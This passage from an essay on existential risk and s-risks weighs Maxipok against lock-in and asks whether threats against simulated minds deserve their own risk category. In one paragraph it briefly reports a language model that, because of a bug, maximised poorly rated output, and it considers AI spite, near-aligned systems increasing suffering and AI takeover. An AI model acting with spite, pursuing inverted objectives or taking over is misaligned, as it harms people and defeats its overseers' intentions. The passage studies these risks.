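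One of the article's main objections to Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If some groups use their share well and others don't, the total value could fall anywhere between very high and zero. Threats would make the possible outcomes vary more, because forced concessions would change each group's share and carrying out threats would use part of it to cause harm.

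To separate the two ways of improving the future, the article uses a simple formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. The subscript *b* stands for what happens if someone does nothing useful, and *x* for what happens if they act. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the gain from acting is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

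The first part is the action's existential impact. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving civilisation better or worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, the strong world government in the example has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, despite the net loss.

The formula can also be used to roughly compare threats with extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a future without executed threats would be worth 0.1. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point then adds 0.001. If executed threats used 1 per cent of resources and harms weighed the same as benefits, they would reduce the future's value from 0.1 to 0.089. If these threats were otherwise certain to be executed, preventing them would add 0.8 × 0.011,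 or 0.0088. Removing an 11 per cent chance of such threats would therefore be worth about as much as reducing extinction risk by one percentage point.

If harms counted 100 times as much, the same threats would reduce the future's value to about −0.9. Removing a 1 in 800 chance of them would then be worth as much as removing the percentage point of extinction risk. But a future that bad would count as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok already gives people a reason to prevent it. The rule is weak here because it treats all existential catastrophes alike, although this one would be about nine times as far below zero as the ordinary good future was above it. Sotala and Gloor note that a 2013 chart by Bostrom has a column for "hellish" outcomes, which would be worse than extinction, but no concrete example in it.

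*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that theories can't support Maxipok if they limit how good the future can be but not how much suffering counts against it. It considers theories on which a happy civilisation in one solar system would be nearly as good as any future could be. Using all 10^22 star systems to cause suffering would then be about 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would therefore have a negative expected value if the chance of that outcome were greater than about 1 in 10^22. This example also shows how easily a calculation with unlimited harms can end up depending on a minute probability, as it did for the target of Pascal's mugging.

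Instead of Maxipok, the article recommends avoiding bad "lock-in" events, which fix values, institutions or the distribution of power more or less forever, and improving the ones that do occur. It would prioritise any challenge where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 per cent. In the equal-weights example, executed threats would reduce a surviving civilisation's value by 11 per cent, so a decision that changed their probability by one percentage point would meet that threshold.

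The decisions that matter most for these threats will probably be about other issues. The article's examples of possible lock-in include the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. Those rights would affect whether anyone could lawfully hold simulated minds hostage, and the allocation of resources would affect how many hostages each power could create. An analyst who looked only for extinction risks might ignore both issues.

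### Should simulation threats have a category of their own?

If everyone stopped caring about digital minds, threats to hurt them would lose their power, but careless employers and sadists would probably hurt more of them. A sadist would hurt them whether or not anyone else responded, so the obvious defence is to keep sadists away from powerful computers. Against a threatener, the target can also change its own policy, hide how it votes or adopt a surrogate goal. None of these additional measures would stop a sadist or a natural hazard such as an asteroid.

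Alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, is the standard remedy for catastrophe from AI, but it may not be enough either. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks alignment work would help in some ways, since an uncontrolled AI might be especially willing to start conflicts. But an aligned system could also obey a malevolent owner. A system whose training almost succeeded could be worse than one indifferent to people, because it would care about suffering but might try to increase it. In an OpenAI experiment, a bug led a language model to produce as much as it could of what people rated poorly, instead of as little as possible.

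The guide therefore makes a case for separate work on cooperation between AI systems, which has received much less attention than alignment. Preventing the worst conflicts might require controlling only some features of an AI, such as a tendency towards spite, which could be easier than aligning it completely.

However, lists of risks already include simulation threats, both among intentional s-risks and under mind crime. If a target gives in, the result may be an AI takeover, a permanent tyranny or extinction, which analysts have studied for other reasons. Someone could also make the same demands by threatening animals or people instead of simulated minds.

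A separate entry could also lead to double counting. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent, including 2 per cent for takeovers that involve threats to simulated minds. Adding another 2 per cent for simulation threats would count those cases twice. The analyst would need to add something only for outcomes that the first estimate left out, such as threats carried out between powers that both survive.

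The case for treating simulation threats as a separate category is stronger when planning how to prevent a catastrophe than when estimating its total probability. Saad was planning for prevention when he listed manipulation separately from malevolence among the ways simulations could go wrong. His list helps readers notice a mechanism they might have missed, even if the dangers on it aren't independent of one another.

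### How likely, and how important?

None of these writers gives a probability for an s-risk caused by threats. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks as a whole are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Their historical evidence comes mainly from slavery, factory farming and deliberate cruelty. Slavers and farmers mostly caused suffering because it was profitable or because they didn't care, so these examples are weak evidence about how often a future power would cause suffering to extort someone.

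The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main aim is to reduce s-risks, is more cautious. Its guide says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, because there is no direct evidence of them and most agents want to use the future for something other than suffering. But it adds that technology will give powerful agents more ways to cause suffering if they have something to gain from it, even if they don't want it for its own sake. Such agents would include those who make threats.

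How much effort the problem deserves depends on more than its low probability. The guide argues that an extra researcher might achieve more on s-risks than elsewhere because so few people work on them, and that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than creating a very good future. It concedes that this is unclear, and that people who expect the future to be very good have reason to care more about extinction.

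MacAskill once thought that the future's expected value, if humanity survived, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. In the summary of his essay with Moorhouse, he writes that trade and compromise raise it comfortably above 1 per cent, but only if one sets aside s-risks, which he calls "a big caveat". His more optimistic figure therefore leaves out much of the harm that executed threats could do. In the essay, he and Moorhouse urge people to prevent threats but do not estimate how likely those threats are.

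*ASI Already Knows About Torture* objects that ordinary threats would take fewer resources and influence more people. This objection is strongest when applied to today's politicians. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a later period, in which powers with superintelligent advisers divide up the stars and can make almost any promise binding. Nobody has observed such powers, so neither the critics nor Moorhouse and MacAskill can be sure whether they would ignore simulated hostages or devote even a millionth of their resources to them.
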